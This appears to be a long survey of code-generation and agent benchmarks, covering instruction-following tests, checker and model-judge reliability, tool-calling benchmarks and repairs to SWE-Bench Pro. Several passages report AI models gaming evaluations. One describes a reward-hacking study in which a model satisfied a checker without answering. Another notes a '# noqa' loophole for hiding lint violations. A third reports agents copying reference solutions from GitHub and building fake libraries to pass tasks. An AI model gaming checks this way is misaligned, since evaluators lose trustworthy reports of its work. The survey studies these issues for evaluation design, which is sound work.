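The researchers tested 31 models in two ways. In one, the model received the task and all the instructions in a single prompt. In the other, it first wrote a program for the original task and then revised it as the instructions arrived one at a time. To measure whether the extra instructions made programs less correct, they calculated the relative loss in the pass rate:

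$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

Here $S_0$ is the pass rate on the original tasks and $S_k$ the pass rate with k instructions added. With a single prompt, the average loss on BigCodeBench tasks was about 2.5 percent for one instruction and 6 percent for five. Since the average original pass rate was 48 percent, a loss of 6 percent is about 3 percentage points. A few models, including Claude 4 Opus, improved according to the paper's tables, although its introduction describes a drop for every model.

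The models had much more trouble following all of the instructions. These are results for BigCodeBench tasks with a single prompt:

| Model | Passes tests, original task | Passes tests, five instructions | Follows one instruction | Follows all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.1% | 52.1% | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| o4-mini | 52.3% | 47.3% | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 45.6% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
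| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% | 49.6% | 82.2% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.2% | 48.7% | 67.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.6% | 42.2% | 64.6% | 10.1% |

The steep fall from one instruction to five can happen even if the instructions don't interfere with each other. When Claude 4 Opus received five instructions, it followed 85.6 percent of them on average. If its success on each instruction were independent of the others, it would follow all five in 0.856⁵ of tasks, or 46.0 percent, which is close to the actual 46.8 percent.

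The last column also includes programs that fail the functional tests. If following instructions and passing tests were unrelated, only about a quarter of Claude 4 Opus's programs would do both.

Giving the instructions one at a time raised the share of programs that followed all of them by about 3 to 4.5 percentage points on BigCodeBench tasks. But with five instructions, the average drop in the pass rate grew from about 6 to more than 9 percent, probably because each revision is another chance to break working code.

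The tests themselves may cause some of the lost passes. If a test replaces Python's `open` with a mock, no real file exists. A program that follows the instruction to use `pathlib` bypasses the mock, looks for the file and crashes. Zhong and colleagues advise against using this instruction for code that calls `open`. The effect on the averages must be small because there are so few library instructions.

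### Long prompts and complex instructions

These results show that BigCodeBench scores are a poor guide to whether a model will follow instructions about how to write code, despite the claim that the benchmark's long prompts measure how well a model follows complex instructions. Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-V3 have nearly the same score on the original benchmark, but Claude 4 Opus followed all five added instructions more than four times as often. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are also tied on the original tasks but far apart on the added instructions.

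Following an instruction affects the score only if a test checks it. If a prompt contains ten requirements and the tests check six, a model that meets only those six gets the same score as a model that meets all ten. Adding untested requirements would make the prompt longer and perhaps more confusing, but the benchmark still wouldn't measure whether the model met them.

Each task gets a single pass or fail, so a failure doesn't show which instruction the model missed. To measure instruction following directly, a benchmark needs a separate check and a separate result for each instruction.

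Passing a BigCodeBench task does at least require a model to follow several instructions about results at once, such as what to return and which errors to raise.

### Which models people prefer

Zhong and colleagues also compared their scores with votes on LMArena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. The site had turned more than 800,000 votes on coding questions into a rating for each model. The researchers combined the two kinds of score with a weight α between 0 and 1:

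$$\text{combined score} = \alpha \cdot \text{instruction score} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{pass rate}$$

The instruction score is the share of programs that follow a single added instruction. On BigCodeBench tasks, the combined score correlated best with the ratings at α = 0.4. When the researchers compared only the order of the models, the best α was 0.7. The instruction score alone predicted that order better than the pass rate alone, by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. On LiveCodeBench problems, the pass rate was the better predictor.

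The researchers conclude that instruction following is the main difference between advanced models in everyday programming. This result may be partly because most of the models have similar BigCodeBench pass rates. Of the 31 models, 28 solved between 45 and 54 percent of the tasks, while instruction scores ranged from 65 to 89 percent.

The comparison also can't show that people prefer a program because it has short lines or neat docstrings. The voters asked their own questions and did not see these 30 instructions, and a generally better model may both follow instructions and give more useful answers. The researchers also chose the best mixing weight, α, using the same models for which they report the correlation. Because α can be 0 or 1, the mixture's correlation on those models can't be lower than that of either score alone.

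### Several turns and several constraints

*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers instructions that arrive during a conversation. It takes 50 tasks from MBPP and 72 from DevEval, a benchmark based on real projects. Its nine types of follow-up instruction are based on comments from code reviews and include handling an extra error, adding a feature and keeping the code simple. GPT-4o drafted 879 instructions, each with its own test, and experienced developers corrected them.

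Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60.0 percent of the standalone tasks without extra instructions, 50.9 percent with one instruction, and 26.4 percent over several rounds. The other eight models lost 16 to 23 points between one instruction and several rounds. The program had to pass the tests for all the instructions so far, so the standard rose with every round, and the drop may not mean that models forget earlier requests.

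In a better comparison, models received the same instruction either in the first prompt or in a second round. Seven models did worse when the instruction came later, and two did better. The difference was usually a few points, so timing explains much less of the decline than the growing number of requirements does.

Separate tests also make failures easier to interpret. In one case, code from a small Qwen model raised the required `ValueError` but with a different message from the one in the instruction.

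*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) uses a wider range of constraints. It contains 1,000 Python tasks, 183 from BigCodeBench, with about seven constraints attached to each. GPT-4o-mini helped write the constraints and graded the answers without running any tests. In one example, a program had to register users on a website and store their passwords as hashes, which are scrambled values that are hard to reverse. The model's program stored the passwords as plain text.

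GPT-4o met 92.4 percent of the constraints on average, but met every constraint in only 65.6 percent of tasks. The judge considered its program fully correct and fully compliant in 47.9 percent of tasks. The best model, o3-mini, reached 96.7, 84.0 and 72.0 percent on the same three measures. Models did worst on constraints on security and efficiency.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced IFCodeBench in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*. A model added constraints to existing problems one at a time. After each addition, it had to write a program that met all the constraints so far and passed the functional tests, which ensured that the constraints didn't contradict each other. People then checked the 530 problems in the final benchmark.

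With one to three instructions, GPT-5.2 followed all of them in 96.5 percent of problems. With seven or more, that share fell to 76.8 percent, and the share of solutions that passed the functional tests fell from 95.8 to 87.2 percent. But many of the constraints are artificial. One generated example asks whether a word's letters can form a palindrome, and requires exactly one `while` loop and a global variable named `palindrome_check_enabled`. Few programmers would ask for this, whereas many projects enforce rules like those in SWE-IF.

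| Benchmark | Tasks | Instructions per task | How it grades instructions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-IF | 2,195 | 5 | Linter rules and other deterministic checkers | With a single prompt, the best model follows all five on 46.8% of BigCodeBench tasks |
| CodeIF-Bench | 122 | About 7 | A test for each instruction | Pass rates fall by about 20 points over several rounds |
| CIFE | 1,000 | About 7 | GPT-4o-mini as judge | The best model meets every constraint in 84.0% of tasks |
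| IFCodeBench | 530 | From 1 to more than 7 | Syntax-tree checkers, also a model judge | GPT-5.2 falls from 96.5% to 76.8% as instructions increase |

The percentages are not comparable, because the benchmarks use different models and instructions.

### Checkers and model judges

Deterministic checkers are cheap and consistent, but they enforce only the rule that someone has programmed, which may differ from the instruction. Huang and colleagues print the code of a checker for instructions such as "do not define a variable named `index`". It looks for ordinary assignments:

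```python
index = 0                   # the checker finds this variable
for index in range(3):      # the checker misses this one
    print(index)
```

A program that contains only the loop passes even though it breaks the instruction. The checker can also reject a correct program. For example, the line `found, count = False, 0` follows an instruction to define `found`, but the checker doesn't recognize the double assignment.

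The checkers in SWE-IF have a different loophole. Ruff ignores a violation if the line ends with the comment `# noqa`, and the command given in the paper doesn't turn this feature off, so a model could hide a violation by adding the comment. The paper doesn't report that any model did this, but it proposes using the checkers as a reward in training, which could teach models to do it.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show that a model writing ordinary text can pass instruction checks without giving a useful answer. In their example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in its answer and wrote little more than the numbers, which satisfied the checker but did not answer the question. When they trained small models with checker verdicts as the reward, the average share of prompts for which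 a model met every constraint rose from 27 to 45 percent, but answer quality, as rated by a model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In code, functional tests offer some protection, because a program that follows every style rule but does nothing useful fails them. A reward for code should therefore include both functional tests and instruction checks.

Model judges can assess instructions that are hard to turn into a rule, such as protecting passwords or keeping a design simple, but they also make mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that judges tend to find fault with correct code, and that asking them for explanations and corrections can make this worse. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), verdicts also depend on which judge is used, how the task is formatted and how the prompt is worded. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*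 (2025) finds that judges are fairly good at ranking programs but give scores that are too low. Rule-based measures were better than the judges at identifying high-quality code among working programs, although they were not very accurate either.

Researchers often measure a judge's reliability with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In CIFE, the judge's kappa with human developers was 0.83, about the same as the developers' agreement with each other. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the judge and experienced reviewers agreed on 89.4 percent of 480 items, for a kappa of 0.78.

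A judge that is right 89.4 percent of the time is good for single verdicts, but errors accumulate when a score requires a program to meet every constraint. If the judge's errors are independent, it gets all seven verdicts right for only 46 percent of programs. Such a score can be quite inaccurate even when kappa is high.

Huang and colleagues graded the IFCodeBench programs with both methods. They describe the results as closely aligned, and for most models they are. But on problems with seven or more instructions, Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, followed every instruction 64.0 percent of the time according to the checkers and 79.2 percent according to the judge. Gemini 3 Pro was 15 points ahead of Seed-OSS on the checkers' scores but slightly behind it on the judge's. Without human verdicts on the same programs, it's unclear which scores are right.

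Newer benchmarks combine the two methods. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts to check objective constraints, such as the number of lines, and judge agents to check the rest. Its 100 software projects average 91 constraints each, spread over about seven turns. Some constraints concern how the agent works, such as a requirement to plan before editing a file. Neither functional tests nor a checker that reads the finished code can detect whether the agent did this, so the judge also needs a record of its actions. *OctoBench* (2026) points out that most evaluations on whole projects still grade only the outcome.

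The best model on MTAC-IFBench, GLM-5.2, broke about 20 percent of the constraints, and most models followed every constraint in fewer than 10 percent of turns. With 13 constraints per turn, a model that followed each one 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of them in about 5 percent of turns.

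## Library calls in code compared with tool calls by agents

*Seed-Coder* describes library functions as tools, and calling them does require some of the same skills as an agent's tool calls, the structured requests that it sends to outside software. But an agent also has to do things that a BigCodeBench task never requires, such as reading the result of one call before choosing the next. A high BigCodeBench score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model would make a good agent.

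### Booking a meeting in code and through tools

Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet for an hour on December 8, as early in the working day as possible. A model that writes code could use a calendar library, here an imaginary one:

```python
import office_calendar as cal

def book_meeting(people, day):
    busy = set()
    for person in people:
        busy.update(cal.busy_hours(person, day))
    for hour in range(9, 17):
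        if hour not in busy:
            return cal.create_meeting(people, day, hour)
    raise ValueError("no free hour")
```

Ana has an appointment at 9 and Ben has one at 10, so the program books 11 o'clock.

An agent could have the same two functions as tools. Its first tool call would look like this:

```json
{"name": "busy_hours", "arguments": {"person": "Ana", "day": "2026-12-08"}}
```

The software around the model runs the call and gives the model the result. The model then writes the next call:

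| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `busy_hours` for Ana | 9 |
| 2 | `busy_hours` for Ben | 10 |
| 3 | `create_meeting` for both at 11 | Meeting created |

An agent making tool calls has no loop to search for a free hour, so the model has to compare the results itself. This is easy with two people's schedules but not with forty.

| | Library calls in a program | Tool calls by an agent |
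|---|---|---|
| Source of the API description | Mostly the model's memory | A list of tools in the prompt |
| What executes the call | Python, once the program is complete | The agent's software, between the model's steps |
| Whether the model sees the result | Not in a standard BigCodeBench run | Yes |
| Whether errors are reversible | Yes, because the grader can discard the environment | Only if the service offers a way |

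Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes the usual process, in which the agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and passes their descriptions to the model. The software then sends any call the model writes to the server and returns the result to the model. The model doesn't need to remember the name `busy_hours`, but it must understand the description.

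Errors are harder to reverse on a live service. An agent that books the wrong hour can cancel the meeting, but Ana and Ben may already have read the invitation. The agent also has to know about the wrong booking to cancel it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studied this problem in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The researchers restored 65 tasks to a point where the agent had just changed a database, then varied the agent's record of the change separately from the data in the apps. As the title indicates, a clean record does harm if the apps still contain the error, presumably because the agent then has no reason to fix it.

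### Four ways to grade tool calls

The simplest way to check a tool call is to compare its function name and arguments with those of an expected call. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) does this with syntax trees, so the order of named arguments and the formatting don't matter, but the types must be right. This kind of check is easy to set up because it doesn't need a working tool, such as a real calendar. However, it can reject a valid call that differs from the expected one.

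Another method is to execute the call, which shows whether the tool exists and accepts the arguments. *TinyLLM* (2025) notes that BFCL also reports this. But a call can run without an error and still do the wrong thing, such as booking the wrong hour.

A grader can instead ignore the calls and check the final state, such as whether the calendar contains the right meeting. Any sequence of calls that produces the right result then passes. To catch unwanted changes, the grader also has to compare the rest of the data before and after the task.

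The four methods can give different verdicts on the same behavior:

| What the agent does | Calls match | Calls run | Right meeting exists | No unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 11 o'clock with a different search tool and books it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Books 10 o'clock, when Ben is busy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Books 11 o'clock but also cancels Ben's appointment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
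| Uses a parameter called `time`, which the tool lacks | No | No | No | Yes |

Comparing the entire database with an expected version covers the last two methods at once, but it can be as overspecific as a bad unit test. If the request doesn't specify a meeting title, for example, an exact comparison may reject every title except the expected one.

Grading errors are common in tool-calling benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 verdicts from four such benchmarks, with one model tested on each. The experts disagreed with 92 verdicts, or 18.5 percent. In one case from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 and left the database in the right state, but it was marked as failing because the grader looked for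 "1628", a total that included the canceled flights.

In another case, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged. Checking only the final state of the database can't distinguish an agent that rightly makes no change from one that gives up.

Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem. Experts disagreed with 29 of 95 verdicts on LiveMCPBench, which uses such a judge. The same model scored from 57.9 to 76.8 percent across 23 complete runs of that benchmark. Both the agent's behavior and the judge's criteria changed between runs, so the judge may not account for the whole range.

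### Function calls, apps and customer service

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built BFCL from functions written by experts and contributed by users. Some tasks test whether a model can recognize that it should not call any function. The current version, BFCL v4, adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to changes in format, according to *BFCL-v4*, from the documentation of the evaluation tool EvalScope.

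In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 309 of BFCL v4's simpler tasks, in which the model responds to a single request. With ordinary JSON calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 86.4 percent. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81.9 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, scored 72.2 percent. The older model is unlikely to be the better agent. Valid calls that the grader marked wrong may explain part of the gap. Vaghasiya and colleagues disputed 40 of the 200 BFCL verdicts they reviewed, though those 200 also included longer tasks.

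AppWorld is closer to BigCodeBench because its agents act by writing Python. It simulates nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Spotify, with 457 APIs and the data of about 100 fictional people. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld's 750 tasks require an average of 9.8 API calls and about 50 lines of code. The agent can run some code, read the output and continue. Unit tests then check whether the agent completed the task and how the apps' data changed.

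Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page lists results for eight agents, mostly with older models. An agent using Qwen3-14B passed 73.2 percent of tasks, compared with 62.1 percent for GPT-4.1 and 47.4 percent for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scores measure complete agents, so the small Qwen model's lead may come from special training or from the software around it.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) extends AppWorld with tasks that are impossible, leave out necessary information or require the user's confirmation. For example, an agent asked to buy a shirt may have to find out the size before ordering.

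The τ-bench family also tests how well an agent communicates with a user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the company Sierra introduced the original *τ-bench*. A language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following a company's rules. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and its chance of solving a retail task in all eight attempts was below 25 percent.

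τ²-bench, from June 2025, added 114 technical-support tasks in which the customer can also use tools, for example to change a phone's settings. Leading models have nearly solved this part. The tracker LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent.

In March 2026, Sierra released the current version, *τ³-Bench*, with fixes to older tasks and a harder set of banking tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right policy, and some of the tools it needs are mentioned only in those documents. At release, GPT-5.2 solved about 25 percent of them. Even when agents were given exactly the right documents, the best result was about 40 percent, so search was not the only difficulty. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had reached 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page.

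τ³-Bench also includes spoken conversations. The best voice agent solved 67 percent of tasks in April 2026, up from 30 percent in August 2025, while the best text models reached about 85 percent (Sierra's *τ-voice* report). Voice agents often failed at the start because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't identify the customer.

### E-Bench, a benchmark built on MCP

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, built *E-Bench*, which provides MCP tools for imitations of three products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. The meeting planner has 995 fictional employees, and its tasks are much larger versions of the task with Ana and Ben. An agent may have to choose participants, find a time when they are all free, book a room, create the meeting and update every calendar. Meeting tasks change 48.5 database rows on average and 221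 at most.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tasks with direct access to the database, while the tested agents had only the products' ordinary tools. Three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, then attempted each task with the same direct access, and the researchers kept a task only if at least two of them reproduced the expected changes. An agent passes if it makes exactly those changes, with no partial credit. This grading catches unwanted changes, but it depends on every request having a single right outcome.

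Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models on all 323 tasks, first with tool calls only and then with the option of writing Python code that calls the same tools. These are the average success rates over three attempts for six of the models:

| Model | Tool calls only | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 69.2% |
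| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 47.7% |

Even the best model, Kimi K3, was inconsistent. With tool calls only, it solved 87.6 percent of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8 percent all three times.

### Which abilities overlap

Library calls and tool calls both require a model to choose arguments. Passing the wrong type to a pandas function is much the same mistake as sending a date in the wrong format to a calendar tool. The causes differ somewhat, because a BigCodeBench prompt contains no documentation for its libraries, whereas a tool's description normally lists its parameters.

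Library calls in code and tool calls by agents both require a model to combine several steps, but some tool-calling tests don't fully check this. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, each function was a stand-in that only returned its own arguments. One task was to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The first function did not return the circumference, so the model calculated it separately with Python's `math` module. A high score on such tasks shows that a model can plan a chain of calls, but not that it can use one call's result as input for the next. BigCodeBench does test this, since a program usually fails if it passes on a result in the wrong form.

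Other abilities matter much more for agents, such as selecting from a large list of tools, which BigCodeBench largely avoids testing by naming the libraries. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026), an experiment with 42 simulated office tools, the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B solved 89.1 percent of tasks when it had to search for tools and 100 percent when it received only the necessary ones. The short list also revealed part of the solution, so poor selection may not explain the whole gap. But when Patel and colleagues added irrelevant tools to bring the list to 128 functions, accuracy with JSON calls fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average, although they used just 31 tasks for this test.

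An agent may also have to ask the user a question, such as which of two employees named Ben the user means. A model in a standard BigCodeBench run can't ask what an unclear prompt means, so it has to guess. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes When2Call, a separate benchmark that tests how a model chooses between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and doing neither.

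The usual BigCodeBench test also doesn't measure whether a model can recover from errors, since a program that crashes fails. An agent that tries to book a room that is already taken can read the error and book another. But it has to keep track of what it has already done, or it may create the meeting twice.

Permissions are another difference. Looking at Ben's calendar is harmless, but creating or canceling a meeting may need approval. The software around the model can require this but doesn't always. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) shows code from NextChat, a chatbot application, that logs the model's requests but otherwise passes them straight to the tools. In that case, only the model's judgment prevents an unauthorized change, and BigCodeBench doesn't test that judgment.

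### Agents that act by writing code

An agent can combine code and tools by writing a short program in which each function call becomes a tool call, as in AppWorld. The software runs the program in a sandbox and shows the model the output. Patel and colleagues cite a 2024 study, CodeAct, in which this method raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20 percent and took 30 percent fewer turns.

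The clearest advantage of code is that it can use loops. When a task required many independent JSON calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 made every call if the task required up to 70, but it never made all 100 when the task required that many. With code, it made all 100. On E-Bench, allowing code reduced the average number of separate tool calls from 60 to 16, because one program can contain many calls.

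Code raised the scores of all 11 models on E-Bench, by about 9 percentage points on average. The gain was largest, 10.6 points, for tasks that require filtering data by several conditions, and smallest, 7.6 points, for tasks that depend on exact limits, such as whether a room is large enough. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with reasoning. But these gains differ by only 3 points, and many tasks belong to more than one category.

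On BFCL v4, 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON calls. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. They often wrote the characters `\n` instead of a new line, which caused a syntax error in any program longer than one line. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can write ordinary Python programs, so their low scores come from trouble placing code inside a tool call.

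Rai's experiment points to a closer link with library calls. A model that uses JSON calls can look at a result before deciding what to do with it. A model that writes a program has to know in advance whether `busy_hours` returns a list of numbers or, say, a dictionary with a field called `hours`. Rai added a short description of each tool's return value to the code version, then repeated the test without these descriptions. These are the shares of 119 tasks that three open-weight models solved:

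| Model | JSON calls | Code, return values described | Code, return values not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON calls. Programmers need the same kind of knowledge to use a library, but BigCodeBench tests it only for well-known libraries. Qwen did well either way, perhaps because it used some of its three allowed runs per task to inspect the results. The 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

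Writing code also makes permissions harder to manage. With separate tools, a user can let the agent call `busy_hours` without asking but require approval for `create_meeting`. *DADL* (2026), a proposal for describing tools to agents, points out that code replaces the separate tools with one general tool for running programs, so the user can no longer set permissions tool by tool. The sandbox can still check each call inside the program, but developers have to build that check and adapt their approval screens to it.

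### Whether one score predicts the other

The studies by Patel, Zheng and Rai compare two ways of using tools, which gives an idea of how much model rankings can change when only the form of the calls changes. On E-Bench, the rank correlation between the 11 models' scores with and without code is about 0.85. On BFCL v4, it is about 0.45 for all 14 models, but about 0.85 without the three that had trouble with new lines. The studies don't compare BigCodeBench scores with agent scores. BigCodeBench and a tool-use benchmark also differ in their tasks and graders, so the rank correlation between them is probably below 0.85.

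*APTBench* (2025) compared scores on general benchmarks with scores on two agent benchmarks, τ²-bench's retail tasks and Terminal-Bench. One of the general benchmarks was EvalPlus, whose tasks need few libraries. The paper concludes that general scores predict agent performance poorly. One reason may be that leading models had almost the same general scores, which leaves little difference to predict from. A benchmark with more library calls, like BigCodeBench, might predict agent performance somewhat better.

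The closest evidence about BigCodeBench itself is its weak correlation with Terminal-Bench among the larger models in IQuest's report, but Terminal-Bench agents don't have to question a customer or choose from a list of business tools.

There is no established figure for how well BigCodeBench scores predict results on BFCL, AppWorld or τ-bench. The data for a comparison with BFCL do exist. *BenchScope* (2026) studies how much independent information benchmarks provide, and it uses task-by-task results from both BigCodeBench and BFCL.

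## From single functions to real software work

Professional programmers mostly change existing programs and rarely write a ten-line function in isolation. Suppose the shop's monthly sales report ignores refunds, and the owner asks a developer to include them. The developer first has to ask whether a refund counts in the month of the sale or the month the shop paid it. The developer then reads the project, finds every place that uses the monthly totals, and decides whether the work needs another library. The change may involve several files, such as the calculation, the report page, and the tests. After running the program and fixing whatever breaks, the developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it. Later, someone has to keep the report working when pandas or the payment system changes.

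| Step | BigCodeBench task | SWE-Bench Pro task |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the request | No, the model has to guess | No, a written specification answers most questions |
| Read the project | No | Yes |
| Choose dependencies | Hardly, because the prompt names the libraries | Hardly, because the agent has no internet access |
| Edit several files | No, only one function | Yes |
| Run and debug the program | Not in a standard run | Yes |
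| Pass review | No | No |
| Keep the code working | No | In part, through tests of existing features |

SWE-Bench Pro, a repository-level benchmark, adds several steps that BigCodeBench leaves out.

### How SWE-Bench Pro works

SWE-Bench Pro follows the pattern of SWE-bench, an older benchmark whose tasks come from changes that people made to real projects. The agent receives a task description and a copy of the project from before the change. It can read and edit the files and run commands, and a grader then runs hidden tests. The original public version of SWE-Bench Pro had 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tasks require changes to an average of 107 lines in four files.

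Some of the hidden tests fail on the old project and should pass after the change, such as a test that checks whether a refund is subtracted from a month's total. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, such as a test of a month without refunds. These tests of existing features cover a small part of maintenance, because they can catch a change that breaks something, but they can't measure how easy the new code will be to change a year later.

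### The repair of 480 tasks

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version with 642 tasks. They had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66 percent of the original set. Language models looked for faults by comparing instructions with tests and examining failed attempts. Twenty-three software engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks.

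After one engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The team kept the new instruction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check is stricter than running the reference solution alone, because it shows that the text contains enough information for someone else to pass the tests.

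| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading software or environment could decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the instruction did not mention | 119 | 22 |
| The tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gave away details of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
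| Other | 15 | 6 |

One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the program had to use the name of its folder instead. Two agents did this and returned `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a rule missing from the instruction. No system had solved the task before the engineers added this rule, but afterward all five systems in a comparison solved it.

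The 66 percent figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the verdicts were wrong. For 223 tasks, the team changed only grading files, often so that the grader would run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Fifteen of the repairs fixed no fault, and six of the removed tasks had no confirmed fault. Dan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's lower estimate that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that such faults are common in real projects because people wrote the descriptions and tests for each other, often during long discussions, and a test for one change can be too strict for other solutions.

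Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the revised tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9 percent, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, 87.2 percent. At least one leading model solved each task. The comparison may slightly favor Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because the team used those two models' failed attempts to find faulty tasks and was less likely to notice faults that affected only other models.

Realistic tasks also give agents more ways to cheat. Solutions for public projects are often on GitHub, and one leading model copied the reference solution for 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some agents that could not download a library built a fake one, which worked in their own environment but not in a clean copy. The revised benchmark therefore blocks internet access and grades every change in a fresh environment.

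### Stronger tests and lower scores

Most of the faults that Dan and colleagues repaired could make correct changes fail. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues looked for the opposite error, wrong changes that pass. One of their examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read:

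```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd         # passes the original test
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)    # the reference solution
```

An environment variable's value must be text, so the first version fails if the password is a number. The original test used only the password `secret`, which works with both versions. A new test with a numeric password rejected 25 changes that had passed before.

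Yu and colleagues created such tests by having GPT-5 add tests for code related to each change, then write plausible wrong solutions and tests that reject them. They applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 changes that had passed, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

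In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one change that had passed now failed. Tests for lines that no earlier test had reached raised the number of affected tasks only from 190 to 198, and the tests based on wrong solutions added the other 53.

The average score also fell by 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Yu and colleagues chose these from tasks that at least one agent had solved. The drop would be smaller on the full benchmark, because it includes tasks that no agent had solved, and scores on those could not fall.

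Some of the rejected changes may be correct. The researchers checked the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks copied details of the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead reduces the number of rejected changes from 2,184 to 1,683.

Even the Django test is debatable, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords. The engineers who revised SWE-Bench Pro required the instruction to state any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks. By that standard, the new test may be overspecific, even though converting the passwords to text makes the program more reliable.

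The two studies also disagree about how common weak tests are. Dan and colleagues listed insufficient tests as the main fault in only 34 of 731 tasks, while Yu and colleagues found that about half the tasks in both benchmarks accepted at least one change that a stronger test rejected. This is probably partly because Yu and colleagues ran new tests on many agents' programs, which can reveal gaps that are hard to see by reading. Because the revision of SWE-Bench Pro added almost no tests, some of the changes behind the scores near 99 percent may still contain faults.

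### Tasks based on developers' behavior

Researchers can start from failed AI suggestions instead of finished changes. For *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) analyzed Microsoft's telemetry (automatically recorded usage data) from more than a billion code completions. Their sample favored suggestions that developers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these, and the team grouped the problems into six categories, including API usage, inferring the purpose of code from its surroundings, and continuing an established pattern.

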